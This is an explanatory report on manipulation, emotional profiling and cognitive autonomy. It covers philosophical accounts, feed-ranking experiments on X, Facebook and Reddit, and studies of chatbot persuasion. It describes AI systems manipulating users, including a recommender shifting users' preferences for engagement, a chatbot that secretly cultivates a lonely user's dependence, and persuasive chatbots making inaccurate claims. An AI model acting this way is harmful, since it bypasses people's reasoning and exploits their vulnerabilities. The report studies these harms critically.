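# Manipulation, emotional profiling and loss of cognitive autonomy from AI systems, and how far the law addresses them

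## What do manipulation, emotional profiling and cognitive autonomy mean?

AI systems choose much of what people read and watch, talk with them, and estimate what they feel. This gives the companies behind these systems some influence over users. Most of that influence is ordinary, such as when a map application recommends a route or a chatbot explains a tax form. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning instead of giving them reasons to weigh. Emotional profiling is the use of personal data to estimate what someone feels or what tends to affect them. Cognitive autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs, values and decisions by their own reasoning.

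Governments linked manipulation, emotional profiling and cognitive autonomy before chatbots became common. In the *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019), ministers from the member states of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, warned that finely personalised persuasion may affect people's cognitive autonomy. They called for public debate on where permissible persuasion ends and unacceptable manipulation begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

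### Six kinds of influence

Picture a customer buying a laptop. The shop assistant wants to add an €80 policy against accidental damage.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion broadly, as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. This covers nearly everything the assistant might say to sell the policy. If she quotes the price of a new screen and points out what the policy excludes, she is using rational persuasion, which works through facts and arguments that the customer can examine and reject. She is manipulating the customer if she notices their anxiety about money and dwells on the story of a student who lost a thesis and wept at the counter, until the customer decides out of fear.

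Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, for instance by telling the customer that the manufacturer's guarantee excludes the screen when it does not. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. True statements can mislead too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to stop another person from flying by talking about real recent plane crashes.

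Coercion narrows the options until only one is acceptable. The assistant would be coercing the customer if she held his old laptop, in for repair, and refused to return it until he bought the policy. His reasoning would still work, and she would be relying on it. Nudging changes how the options are presented without removing any or much changing the money or effort each one takes. For example, the order form might list the policy first.

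A chatbot selling the same policy on the retailer's website can persuade rationally by comparing repair prices for the model in the basket. It can deceive by inventing a breakage rate, coerce by withholding a refund it controls, and nudge by making "add cover" the first button. To manipulate, it might draw on a message from three weeks earlier in which the customer mentioned losing a job, and reply that someone in that position cannot afford another financial blow. A human assistant could do this only to a customer she knew well, but the chatbot can do it at any hour to every customer with a stored history.

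### Hidden influence or a faulty state of mind

Two philosophical accounts of manipulation recur in work on AI. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by finding and exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. "Hidden" means the person is not conscious of the influence and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

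Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, looks at the state of mind that the influence produces. Beliefs, desires and emotions have standards: a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. On this account, the customer's fear is faulty if it is far out of proportion to a cracked screen, whether or not the customer notices who caused it.

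Open emotional pressure is a difficult case for Susser and colleagues because they make concealment central to manipulation. Suppose the assistant says that her sales are down and her manager will blame her, and looks close to tears. The customer sees exactly what she is after, feels guilty, and pays. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed; once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) points out that people commonly count guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as manipulation, though all are hard to miss. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023), a paper written with funding from Huawei, also cites research in which nudges kept working on people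 who knew about them. That finding is the more serious problem, because it weakens the reason for making concealment central.

Noggle's account explains the guilt trip better, since the guilt is excessive for an €80 sale. Plain nagging is harder to explain, because a customer who finally pays to end the pestering may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle has since widened the theory into the Mistake Account, which he defends in a 2025 book and in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). In this version, pressure manipulates people by getting them to act against their better judgement, which is a mistake just as a false belief is. But some pressure may not work this way, since a customer who calmly decides that €80 is a fair price for some peace has made no clear mistake.

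The two accounts also disagree about nudges that benefit the person, but this time Noggle's is the more lenient. The standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts salads at eye level and cakes below. Susser and colleagues think this is plausibly manipulative because it uses a bias and is meant to work outside the diner's awareness, though they allow that the benefit may justify it. They do not object to a nutrition label, because it helps people stop and think. Noggle's 1996 test is less likely to count the salad placement as manipulation, since a diner who cares about health and notices the salad is attending to something relevant. That version of the test judges the influence by the influencer's own view of what deserves attention. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which sincere bad judgement would at least not excuse a manipulator.

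Defenders of nudges add that a cafeteria has to put its food somewhere. The Stanford entry replies that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not excuse a job applicant who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door as it closes. The same reply applies to a platform that defends the order of its feed by saying that something has to come first.

Neither account fits every case, and some philosophers have concluded that none will. According to the Stanford entry, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a law needs only an approximate definition that identifies the forms worth regulating. Recent computer science has moved in the same direction. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in people's judgement,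 and covertness as something that often accompanies it. This looser approach seems right for AI systems, because a rule that required concealment would miss a chatbot that openly pleads with a lonely user to stay.

### Does manipulation need an intention?

Both accounts include intention in the definition of manipulation. Susser and colleagues do so explicitly, and *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls Noggle's theory influencer-centered because it depends on what the influencer is trying to do to the other person's attitudes. This becomes a practical problem with software. Suppose a program tests different wordings of the insurance offer and keeps whichever one sells the most policies. After a month it has settled on a message that makes customers feel they are letting their families down. No employee wrote that message to make customers feel guilty, and the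 program has no intentions in the ordinary sense.

One could say that manipulation doesn't require an intention, or that it does and so the program, which has none, manipulates nobody. According to the Stanford entry, many people are likely to dislike both answers. Michael Klenk offers a middle position in which carelessness is enough: to manipulate is to influence someone without regard for whether the method shows them any reason to do what the influencer wants. Marcia Baron had already made a similar argument about people, who can manipulate others by wanting to get their way and being reckless about how, even if they never admit it to themselves. A related proposal attributes the carelessness to the designer, who failed to check what the program would learn.

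Carroll and colleagues instead divide the problem into incentive and intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a recommender system (software that selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user) trained to keep people watching has an incentive to draw them into a long series, because viewers who have already spent hours on it tend to continue. The incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since the system may have had too little data to learn it. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a functional notion of intent, which applies when the behaviour comes from something like planning how to reach an objective and makes no claim about minds. In one version that they review, a system intends an action if it performed it, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own model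 of the world and its own goals. This is hard to measure because nobody can directly inspect a chatbot's model of the world. But if the definition dropped intent altogether, it would include a system that produced a manipulative reply once while trying out options at random.

In financial regulation, market manipulation must be intentional under United States rules but not under British ones. For AI systems, it seems better to classify influence by how it works rather than by intent. The insurance program manipulates if its message bypasses the customer's reasoning, and intention or negligence then matters for deciding what the company owes. Carroll and colleagues insist that unforeseen behaviour does not absolve a system's designers.

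### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues extend the earlier *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) and distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong done by the way a person is influenced, and manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm is the damage from the resulting change in belief or action, and it occurs only if the manipulation works and the change is bad for the person.

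Susser and colleagues regard the process of manipulation as the fundamental harm, even when the manipulator means well. Someone who secretly steers a friend into eating better and exercising makes him healthier, but leaves him unable to understand his own behavior. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues instead that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If so, a rule against process harm would have to specify that right.

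The choice changes how many cases a definition covers. Suppose the insurance chatbot plays on the fears of 1,000 customers. A hundred buy the policy, it is a bad deal for 60 of them, and ten can prove that they would otherwise have refused. A definition based on process covers all 1,000 conversations, one based on bad outcomes covers 60, and one that requires proven damage covers ten. Harm is hard to prove because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues note that for a recommender system, it is unclear whether the comparison should be with posts in order of date, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all.

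This matters for the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues chose a lower bar for their tests because researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm on participants, developers can reliably observe only a model's behaviour before release, and small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. A process test, however, can be too broad. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues review, based partly on bypassed deliberation, a story that plays on its readers' emotions could count as manipulation.

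### From a profile to a weakened judgement

Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Emotional profiling evaluates or predicts feelings, whether a passing state such as loneliness or a lasting disposition such as anxiety about money. The data can come from online activity as well as from cameras and microphones. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to tell from posts, pictures and other activity when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertisements but, as Susser and colleagues point out, did not deny that it could.

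A profile shows a company where and when a person's judgement is weakest, but it influences no one until the company acts on it. For example, when Uber drivers tried to end their shifts, the app showed them how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target, in one case $6 short of $40, so that logging off felt like a loss. To do this, Uber needed to know only how much a driver had earned and when the driver was trying to log off.

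Chatbot users supply the information used to profile them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) imagines a user who writes "I feel so alone and I have no one to talk to." A chatbot that secretly aims to increase dependence, and knows the user is introverted, replies that it can be the one place the user comes to. This reply exploits a weakness identified through profiling. If the user comes back each evening and gets the same reply, the chatbot learns more about them, and they may consult friends, or their own judgement, less often.

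That last step would be a loss of cognitive autonomy, which is more than one bad decision. Susser and colleagues divide autonomy into competency, the capacity to think through options and act on the result, and authenticity, which means that people would on reflection endorse their motives as their own. They argue that manipulation violates both. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology destroys autonomy has to show it by testing. The objection is sound for lasting effects. A customer whom a chatbot frightens into buying an insurance policy may reason as well as ever the next morning, and it would take experiments and usage data to show whether a thousand such conversations would leave that ability intact.

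## How do recommendation feeds shape attention, feeling and opinion?

In many such experiments on recommendation feeds, researchers have hidden posts, moved them up or down, or switched off the ranking, then asked users how they felt and what they thought. The results are easier to interpret if you know how ranking works. X, formerly Twitter, was the first major platform to publish its ranking formula, in 2023.

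### How a feed ranks posts

The software first collects candidate posts. For its "For You" feed, X draws on accounts the user follows and on posts found elsewhere on the platform. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. Finally, the software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

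score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The feed scores each post by how much engagement it is predicted to get and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says in *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that most major platforms use this kind of prediction.

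Suppose that two candidates are competing for the top of a feed. Post A is a friend's photo of a new baby. Post B is a stranger's sneer at the party the user votes for. The model predicts:

| | Like | Reply | "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (baby) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Post B (sneer) | 6% | 5% | 2% |

If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, the baby post scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and the sneering post scores 0.06 + 0.50 = 0.56, so the sneering post ranks first. The company can reverse that order without any change in the posts or the user. If it cuts the reply weight to 2, the baby post ranks first, by 0.22 to 0.16. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 3.5. The company could also leave the reply weight at 10 and give "not interested" a weight of −20. That takes 0.02 off the baby post's score and 0.40 off the sneering post's, so the baby post ranks first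 by 0.28 to 0.16.

Real weights change often. Social Media Today once listed 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then responds to. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released its code again in January 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of a later update, describes about sixty predictions per post, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. These weights multiply the predicted probability that the viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received, so users who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. Reports are so rare that their probability needs a huge weight to affect the score. The software then adjusts the total, for instance by multiplying the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and lowering the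 score of each further post by the same author.

Published code reveals little about which posts a feed will promote. Narayanan points out that this depends on models trained on users' behaviour, which Twitter could not release without violating users' privacy. So researchers have to run experiments to find out how a feed affects people.

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of a post's position. In the experiment, 585 people saw screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts and chose one to three posts out of ten to read further. The list was rotated so that each post appeared in different positions for different participants. Moving a post from first place to somewhere between sixth and tenth cut the odds that people would choose it by about 40%, yet few participants named position as a reason for their choice. The influence went unnoticed, which meets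 one of Susser and colleagues' conditions for manipulation. But although rank affected which posts participants picked, they did not find the top posts more relevant, more trustworthy or better made.

### Why changing people's tastes can pay

The formula above only covers how a user responds to the next post. Many companies also want users to come back next month, and a system trained on that longer-term goal has another way to raise its score.

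Suppose a viewer watches cycling documentaries for ten minutes every evening. The same viewer would watch clips of football pundits arguing for only five minutes at first, but after a week would begin to care about the arguments and watch for twenty. A recommender that maximises tonight's viewing will always choose cycling, which comes to 300 minutes over 30 days. A recommender that maximises the month's viewing will choose football, which comes to 495 minutes (seven evenings at five minutes and 23 at twenty). It gives up some viewing in the first week to change the viewer's interests so that the viewer watches more afterwards.

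Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) model this argument mathematically in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences as an arrow, u, and each item as another arrow, x. Engagement with an item is their product, uᵀx, which is largest when the arrows point the same way. What the recommender shows also turns the user's arrow over time. A recommender that maximises only immediate engagement picks items that fit the current u, while one trained on total engagement over time can also increase engagement by turning u towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. These may be easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, or because people who hold them respond more strongly.

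The researchers then simulated a group of users who began with similar preferences. Users became more predictable if their preferences shifted to either of two other regions, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The long-horizon recommender drove users into one of these regions, and the short-sighted one moved them in the same direction, but less. The long-horizon recommender collected 7.49 units of engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one, but its recommendations were worth −0.08 by users' original preferences, against 1.99. The researchers also trained a version with a penalty for showing items that users would not have liked under their original preferences, or under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Its value by the original preferences rose to 6.21, and its engagement fell to 5.28.

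This shows that the incentive can exist, but it is only weak evidence of how often real systems act on it. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which shifting preferences would pay off, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted shifting occurs in practice. Using people's starting preferences as the standard is also debatable, because people often change their tastes for good reasons, as when a teenager discovers jazz through a feed.

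Companies do optimise for the long run. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has deployed ranking rewards for deeper sessions and for uses of the site beyond a person's established interests, and that engagement and retention rose in its tests. Someone who came for recipes and now plans a garden may be grateful, but we could not tell that person from the football viewer by retention figures alone.

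A recommender can also prolong a temporary change in users' behaviour without anyone planning it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment with a temporary campaign that promoted a social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour and changed what it showed them. The platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The recommender may have found interests that users already had, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a short campaign can have lasting effects than that it changed users' tastes.

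### Feelings change quickly and may not last

In the best-known experiment on feeds and mood, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012 without telling them. It withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. The reverse happened in the other group. The publication caused an outcry about consent. The measured effect was tiny, and word counts are a poor gauge of mood, since people may write less cheerfully just to fit in with their friends.

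For a later study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), researchers asked 806 Twitter users to rate tweets and their own reactions to them. In February 2023, each user rated, in mixed order, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings vary, and by convention a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium). They also made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. Among political tweets, readers' anger rose by 0.37 standard deviations. The users were asked to read and rate each tweet, but someone scrolling at home would skip many of them.

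For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered posts on X as people used it. When the extension moved hostile political posts down, users rated their anger about five points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly four points lower. Moving such posts up raised both ratings by about the same amounts. Calm and excitement didn't change. When the researchers asked users after the experiment about their emotions over the past week, they found no significant difference, so the effects on mood were probably short-lived.

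### Switching the algorithm off and switching it on

Opinions are harder to change than moods, and for several years the best evidence suggested that feeds did not change them. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta enrolled more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content. Their political attitudes and feelings about the other party did not detectably change. Companion studies that removed reshared posts, or reduced posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

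*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) made this result look less favourable to the platforms by testing the switch between ranked and chronological feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users of X to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could switch the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table shows how users who switched differed, in percentage points, from similar users who kept their old feed.

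| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
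| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. A small sample cannot explain the second result, because the group that started with the algorithm was three times as large as the group that started without it.

The last row of the table suggests a reason. X's ranking promoted political activists and showed less from news organisations, whose posts made up 11% of the ranked feed and 27% of the chronological one. Some users who switched the algorithm on began to follow the conservative activists it showed them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so those activists stay in it after the user turns the ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues checked what each person's chronological feed would contain and found 60% more posts by conservative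 accounts for users who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed chronological throughout. People who had used the ranked feed for years had presumably gone through the same process before the experiment began, so they still followed the accounts they had picked up when they turned the ranking off.

The 2020 study switched ranking off for people accustomed to it. Its null result shows that three months without ranking did not change their politics, but it doesn't rule out that ranking had helped form them. Facebook's ranking may also never have had such an effect, since X in 2023 had a different owner and different content. Nobody has published a comparable experiment that switches ranking on for Facebook users. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, losing both the ranking and the accounts they followed, give some support to the explanation that ranking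 had already shaped users' politics. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect was too small to meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

One weakness in the explanation is that people on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default ranked feed, so they may have differed from other users in ways that also made them easier to influence. They were older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for those differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that personality might account for some of it.

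The experiment also does not show that X manipulated anyone. The ranking changed whose arguments users saw, but a user who reads an activist's argument about immigration and finds it convincing may have been persuaded rationally. The experiment did not test whether those posts worked by giving reasons or by frightening people.

### Hostility towards the other side

Turning X's feed algorithm on or off had no significant effect on affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the opposing party and its supporters. But this changes hundreds of posts at once, and some of the changes may offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues instead targeted only hostile political posts. Their browser extension sent each political post to a language model, which checked it for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with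 at least four of these features counted as hostile.

The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. After three days with normal feeds, the extension reordered posts for the treated groups for seven days. For one group, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw about 91% fewer of them. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), these users ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group was. A second experiment added hostile posts from the user's own political side and made people 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the effects were in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused the change. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

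In a later and much larger test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings across Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum. A third promoted constructive posts without demoting any, a fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, and a fifth showed politicians and groups taking positions that defied stereotypes.

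Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they cooled towards their own. The first two rankings described above each had a statistically significant effect. Stray and colleagues found no improvement in well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for opponents, and no drop in support for political violence. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly under the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

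The two projects also tested whether a calmer feed costs the company money. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, neither removing nor adding hostile posts significantly changed how long people stayed or how often they liked and shared posts. In the larger experiment, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These figures offer little support for the claim that a platform cannot afford to demote hostile posts.

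### Do people want what they watch?

To test whether people's behaviour shows what they want, as a platform might argue in defence of engagement ranking, Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking to a chronological selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, where the ranking promoted the angriest material, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations.

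Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 values, such as humility and hedonism. X was more likely to amplify posts into a user's "For You" feed if they conflicted with that user's values than if they matched them. People reply to things that annoy them, and the ranking formula counts a reply as a success whatever its tone. Two smaller experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users weight the values they wanted to see, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones.

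People's stated preferences are not always wise or sincere either. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by those preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But almost all of that improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents stayed about as common as before.

Economists have tested for unwanted use more directly, by offering people ways to restrain themselves. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, gave about 2,000 American smartphone users an app that measured their screen time. Some could also use it to limit their future use of social media and a few other tempting apps. Their use fell by 16% on average, though they had no incentive to set limits other than to restrain themselves. People in full control of their habits would have little reason to do this. The researchers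 also paid some participants to cut down for three weeks, and these participants kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if use is partly a habit. The researchers estimated from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on their economic model, and the experiment did not separate the effects of ranked feeds from those of messages, notifications or boredom.

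Some people stay on a platform only because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that university students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it. The same students would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Their voluntary use of TikTok is therefore weak evidence that they were glad it existed.

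Most users are not addicted in a clinical sense, a distinction that matters in the American social-media addiction trials and the European case against TikTok. Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, found that 18% of the Instagram users they surveyed thought themselves at least somewhat addicted, while only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk. Many more people seem to have a habit they would like to reduce than have a disorder.

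In 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%. Among the heaviest users, the preference reverses, with 44% favouring algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. People who like algorithmic feeds may use them more, or heavy use may make people like them, but a poll taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

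### Small averages and free choices

A sceptic can accept all of these findings and still think the worry overdone. A change of 0.027 standard deviations is very small, given that it took five rankings designed for the purpose and running for six months. Both research teams compare their effects with roughly two and a half to three years of rising polarisation in the United States, but the annual rise is only about 0.6 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

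The sceptic can also point to people's own choices. Milli and colleagues recount studies which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or links on other websites. Critics had earlier feared that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step to extremist videos. Research cited by Stray and colleagues also found that most users see little misleading or untrustworthy material. If a minority goes looking for extreme content, a different ranking will not stop them.

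On X, the ranking affected which accounts people chose to follow, which weakens the argument from choice. A subscription can be both a free choice and a result of earlier recommendations. Studies that treat subscriptions purely as user demand will therefore attribute some of the recommender's influence to the user. Estimates of unwanted use further weaken the argument from choice.

The size of the effects is harder to dismiss, though averages can hide differences between users. A rise of 5.5 percentage points in one opinion could mean that about one user in 18 changed their answer and the rest did not. On X, Republicans and independents seem to have shifted while Democrats barely moved, but Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to be sure. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers. Most people use social media on their phones, so the participants probably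 also saw many unaltered posts.

Ranking may also change what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of information for everyone. A local politician who gets ten times as many replies to insults as to budget figures may start writing more insults, which followers with chronological feeds will also read. An experiment that compares ranked and chronological feeds would miss this effect, because both groups read posts by authors who have adapted to the ranking. Measuring it would require changing the ranking for a whole platform or country and tracking what people post over the following months, which platforms can do but researchers with browser extensions cannot.

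## How persuasive are chatbots, and does their persuasion amount to manipulation?

The experimental feeds that reduced political hostility changed people's feelings by a degree or two on a 100-degree scale. A chatbot can move opinions by more than ten points on a similar scale in 15 minutes, at least among paid study participants.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot or a person trying to change their mind, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared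 for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did, debaters by 8.3 and chatbots by about 13. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

Coaching helped the debaters only slightly. The researchers gave 43 of them eight hours with a tool that showed what the chatbot would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still finished about four points behind the chatbot. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the chatbot to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better or worse than the coached debaters. Its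 lead over the best humans therefore seems to come from how much it can write.

Chatbots were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30–60 second campaign videos on three policy issues and found no consistent evidence that the chatbot persuaded people more.

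### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared how persuasive 19 models were when arguing about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could make a bigger difference, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but dated seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

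The researchers also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI company.

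When the researchers compared strategies, a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques from persuasion research did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, chatbots in its experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

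Unfortunately, chatbots' claims tend to become less accurate as they make more of them. A language model, whose ratings the researchers validated against those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

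The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. A chatbot that has to produce many claims quickly probably runs short of good ones.

### Does it help to know the person?

Many people fear that chatbots will use personal data to find the argument that works on each individual, but the evidence conflicts on how much this adds to their persuasiveness. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that had a little demographic information, which Shen and colleagues describe as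 markedly more persuasive than human debaters. Yet in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal data increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one point.

Differences in study design could explain much of this. Matz and colleagues tested short advertisements, including some for consumer products. An advertisement can't respond to its reader, so it can be tailored to them only by using a profile. In a conversation, someone who says "I'd support the railway, but not if my bus gets cut" has told the chatbot which argument to make. Hackenburg's supposedly unpersonalised chatbots could use such remarks, so a profile had less to add.

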